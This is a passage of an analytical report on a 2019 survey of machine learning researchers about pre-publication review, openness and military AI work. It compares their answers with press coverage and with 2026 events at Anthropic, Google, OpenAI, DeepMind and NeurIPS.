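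Even the simple majority in favor of review depends partly on the answer scale, which had no neutral option. Respondents without a firm view had to lean one way or choose "don't know". Many chose a middle answer when the questionnaire offered one, with 24% saying the priority of safety research was about right and 23% neutral on Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. If 23% had been neutral on review and had come evenly from both sides, support would have fallen to about 48%, still more than the opposition but short of a majority.

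The proposal was also modest. It required no outside reviewer, and authors could have satisfied the definition by holding a serious one-hour discussion and then publishing everything. Support for it is therefore weak evidence that researchers would accept an independent body with the power to stop publication. Even so, a third of respondents objected to it. Some may have feared that a "strong norm or policy" would grow into something more burdensome, but the questionnaire included no question about their reasons.

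### Openness and the release of GPT-2

Machine learning has a strong tradition of open publication, which the same respondents largely supported. Each rated three of seven parts of a research project on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A score of 3 meant researchers should feel encouraged to share, and a score of 4 meant they needed "a very strong reason not to share".

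| Part of the research | Average score | Must be shared every time |
|---|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 | 84% |
| Results | 4.63 | 74% |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 66% |
| Algorithms | 4.30 | – |
| Code | 3.74 | 27% |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 22% |
| Training data | 3.54 | 16% |

Zhang and colleagues present the 22% of respondents who said trained models must always be shared as the low end of the range, but by their own figures even fewer said this about training data. The trained model comes last only on the average score. Counting that 22%, 80% of respondents wanted sharing trained models to be the normal practice, including 31% who thought researchers needed a very strong reason to withhold a model and 27% who thought researchers should feel encouraged to share it.

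Many respondents must have supported both openness and review before publication. If 84% of researchers think a high-level description must always be public and 60% favour review, at least 44% agree with both. The two views are compatible because review applies only to work that might do harm, and it can end with researchers publishing a description and results while withholding something else. Review would also be useful under a rule that researchers need a very strong reason to withhold a model, since someone has to judge whether the reason is strong enough.

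Respondents had a recent example of a restricted release in GPT-2, a language model, or program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published a paper about it, but released only a small version of the model, citing concerns that people could use the full one for "malicious purposes". It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. Zhang and colleagues ran their survey between 16 September and 13 October, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model.

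OpenAI's controversial decision on GPT-2 resembled the pattern in the table, because the company described the work at once and delayed the model. Only the 22% who allowed no exceptions were committed to condemning the delay whatever the reason. For the 31% who demanded a very strong reason, the answer would have depended on how dangerous they thought GPT-2 was. The questionnaire did not mention the case, so respondents' views of it are unknown.

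Researchers may be cautious about sharing models and data for reasons other than fear of misuse. Training data can contain personal information, and a company may regard a trained model as a trade secret. Respondents in industry gave the trained model a lower score than academics did (3.05 against 3.54), though Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups on openness. The gap was larger between respondents who took their first degree in Asia (4.04) and those educated in North America (3.16).

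O'Donovan and colleagues found that most respondents to their 2024 survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source, although they did not define the term. This does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more open since 2019. Agreeing that models should be open-source is a weaker commitment than insisting that every model must be shared, and in 2019, 80% already favoured at least encouraging researchers to share their models.

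Zhang and colleagues analysed responses from about 256 people who had answered the relevant questions. Familiarity with safety research and a wish to give it more priority each predicted greater support for pre-publication review, even when the analysis included both. Neither predicted how openly respondents thought research should be shared, so the study found no evidence that concern about safety made researchers more secretive.

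The second result is less conclusive than the first. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's scores for the three parts of research they happened to see. One person might have rated methods and results, on which nearly everyone favoured openness, while another rated code and a trained model. These differences add noise, and the average could hide a link between concern about safety and reluctance to release trained models specifically. The analysis still makes it unlikely that safety-minded researchers wanted much more secrecy in general.

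## How the findings were used and how researchers have acted since

Zhang and colleagues hoped their findings would improve how researchers, executives and policymakers think about regulating AI. Journalists and commentators have used the survey, mostly as evidence about whom researchers trust. No government, company or conference is known to have made a decision because of it.

### Press coverage and commentary

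Biometric Update's *AI researchers won't be playing 'trust fall' with Facebook. Or China*, a trade press article from August 2021, was almost entirely about the trust scores. It reported that the only organisations researchers trusted less than Facebook were Chinese, naming the government, the military, Baidu and Alibaba. The averages do fall in that order, but Baidu scored only 0.08 points below Facebook on a scale from 0 to 3, well within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese companies scored significantly lower than every American company on the list except Facebook.

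*The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covered more of the survey in *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics* but made several mistakes. It gave the number of respondents as 534 instead of 524, and the share of men as 89%, which is the share among nonrespondents. It also reported that 31% "would resign if their job required them to work on" AI weapons. The answer option included threatening to resign, and the scenario was an employer deciding to research such weapons, whether or not the respondent had to take part.

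The newsletter's worst error was to reverse some of the comparisons with the American public. Researchers rated US-China competition, unemployment caused by automation, and bias in hiring as less important than the public did, and competition with China as far less important, but the newsletter described them as "markedly more concerned" about all three. It then relied largely on these reversed results to argue that the disagreements between researchers and the public called for an active role for the AI community.

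Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, reprinted the abstract by Zhang and colleagues, including its overstatement that "a strong majority" supported review before publication.

The American commentator Matt Yglesias cited the survey in 2025. *Sentences to ponder*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes his sentence about "a big study" in which AI researchers put considerable trust in international bodies and little in armed forces. Yglesias called this "a much more narrow case", so he was apparently using it to illustrate a broader point. His summary is correct, but the quoted sentence gives no date for the survey, and a reader could easily mistake answers from 2019 for current opinion. It also leaves out scientific associations, which scored highest.

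Several later events resemble what respondents said they wanted, but this does not show that anyone acted on the survey. The timing sometimes makes that less likely. For example, NeurIPS introduced new ethics requirements for its 2020 conference, the year before Zhang and colleagues published their results.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2019, respondents opposed work on autonomous weapons much more strongly than work on military logistics. A similar distinction was central to a 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models.

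Anthropic was willing to work with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described records of close ties between the armed forces and four AI companies, including Anthropic. But Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) reported that emails a court later released show the two sides were arguing about safeguards, not about whether the military could have access.

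When Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contracts and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Officials had previously used that label only for foreign companies, to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic sued in March.

On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). A narrower case was then still pending in Washington. The ruling did not bring the business back, and two weeks later the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026).

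Anthropic's position on weapons was close to the average view of the 2019 respondents, but its position on surveillance matched theirs less closely. The surveillance question was about technology for the respondents' own country's intelligence agencies and did not mention domestic targets; 28% supported it and 41% opposed it.

### Letters from staff at Google and OpenAI

The dispute spread to Anthropic's competitors because the Pentagon was negotiating with them too. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. By 27 February 2026 it had 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI, according to Lee (2026). Nolan counted nearly 900 by 10 March. The organisers verified signers but let them stay anonymous, and former employees could sign.

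More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, according to The Decoder, which cited the *New York Times*. Dean later joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI, a position someone could support without objecting to military work.

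OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". After criticism from staff and a boycott by some customers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Protest seems to have won concessions at OpenAI, though the customers may have mattered more than the employees.

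### Google's return to military work

In response to the Project Maven protests, Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed that pledge from its public principles in February 2025. In spring 2026, it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

Under the contract, the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He read OpenAI's contract as giving a firmer guarantee on some kinds of surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a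 small part of it.

Close to 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number of signatories later reached about 1,000. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue. In 2018, a petition with more than 3,000 signatures helped end the Maven contract.

A thousand people are about 0.5% of Google's workforce, which Lee put at 187,000 in mid-2025. That percentage probably understates opposition among the people who build the models, because most employees do not do AI research. Some employees also had no chance to object. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal or the letter, since Google had never clearly announced the contract.

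Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave other reasons why staff had lost influence. Layoffs had made technology workers easier to replace. After 2018, Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder for staff to organise. Several competitors had also accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage.

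A Google director resigned in June over the contracts, calling the decision "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and publicly called it "shameful". He then resigned too, Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

Two more DeepMind employees left in October. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had left. She objected to Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I Am Ashamed of My Work") (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its models and seemed to know little about those uses.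 Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and that staff can raise concerns through safe channels.

Other DeepMind employees are trying to gain influence without leaving. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it respected employees' right to decide and had acted in good faith. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that would let militaries automate killing, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), published on 1 December, before any vote had taken place. In the 2019 survey, avoiding the project was the most popular response to an employer's work on autonomous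 weapons, chosen by 55%. A union agreement could make such refusals a contractual right.

### Few resignations and the 31% figure

Steinhorn puts DeepMind's London staff at 1,200. If 31% of them had resigned, about 370 people would have left that office alone. Press reports identify four people who left Google over military work in 2026, not all of them in London, and the BBC spoke to others who were leaving. This difference does not by itself show that the 2019 respondents didn't mean what they said.

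That conclusion is premature, because the 31% chose "resign or threaten to resign". An employee who threatens to leave but stays, because she gets a concession or changes her mind, has still done what she said she would do. Newspapers would rarely hear of such a threat. They may also miss actual resignations, because some employees have good reason to leave quietly. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in effect barred her from ever criticising Google, and that colleagues feared for their careers if they spoke up.

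The respondents were also in a different position from Google's employees, since most were academics whose employers were unlikely to decide to build weapons. Researchers who object strongly to military work can also avoid joining companies that do it. They would then not be counted among the resignations, even though they had passed up jobs because of their objection.

Above all, Google's deal differed from the scenario in the survey. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if their organisation decided to research lethal autonomous weapons for the military, whereas Google sold access to a general-purpose model under a contract that at least discourages that use. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that current language models are too slow and too large to run inside a drone, and worried more about the precedent for later systems. An employee could sincerely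 intend to resign over a weapons programme and still stay after a deal like this one. Only 11% of the 2019 respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign over surveillance work, and 2% over logistics. A contract for "any lawful purpose" could include weapons, surveillance and logistics work.

The events of 2026 are better evidence of which forms of protest people choose. In 2019, 45% said they would sign a petition over autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. At Google, about 1,000 people signed the letter against the contract, and four are publicly known to have resigned over military work. Even with dozens of unreported resignations, the gap would be far wider than in the survey. Most likely, many of the 31% meant that they would only threaten to resign, although respondents may also have overestimated their willingness to risk their jobs.

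Inaction was probably also more common than the survey answers suggested. Fewer than 1% of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would do nothing if their organisation took it up. Choosing a form of protest from a list is easy, but an employee has to hear about the contract, decide whether it is objectionable, and find colleagues who agree.

### Ethics review at conferences and laboratories

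Researchers' conduct on publication is harder to compare with their answers, because the researchers were asked whether institutions should adopt a policy, not what they would do themselves. The nearest early example came from NeurIPS, which for its 2020 conference required authors to submit an impact statement with each paper for the first time. It also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four on ethical grounds.

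Zhang and colleagues call the impact statement requirement "a form of pre-publication review", but it does not guarantee the serious discussion among authors that their survey question described. A conscientious team might hold that discussion while drafting the statement, but a junior author could also write it in ten minutes after the research was finished, and the paper could appear unchanged.

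The advisers' review had more force, as the four rejections show. It met the survey's condition that the discussion can lead to a real decision. But the advisers did the reviewing rather than the authors, and they could only keep a paper out of the conference. Authors could still publish it elsewhere, and many machine learning researchers post papers online before a conference accepts them. Review inside a university or company can begin earlier, while the authors can still leave out a dangerous detail.

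The survey's definition of pre-publication review also depends on the reasons people discuss. OpenAI said it delayed the full GPT-2 model because of the risk of malicious use, a concern the definition covers. Another laboratory might withhold a model to stop competitors from copying it, or restrict access to its files to prevent theft. Either policy could also reduce misuse. But if the staff who made the decision discussed only market share or computer security, they did not carry out pre-publication review in the survey's sense, even if they published less than a laboratory that did.

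Outsiders can seldom tell these cases apart, because they see what a laboratory withholds but not the discussion that led to the decision. To check whether a laboratory does what most respondents supported, they would need to know who took part in that discussion, how long it lasted, and whether an ethical objection could have changed the decision.
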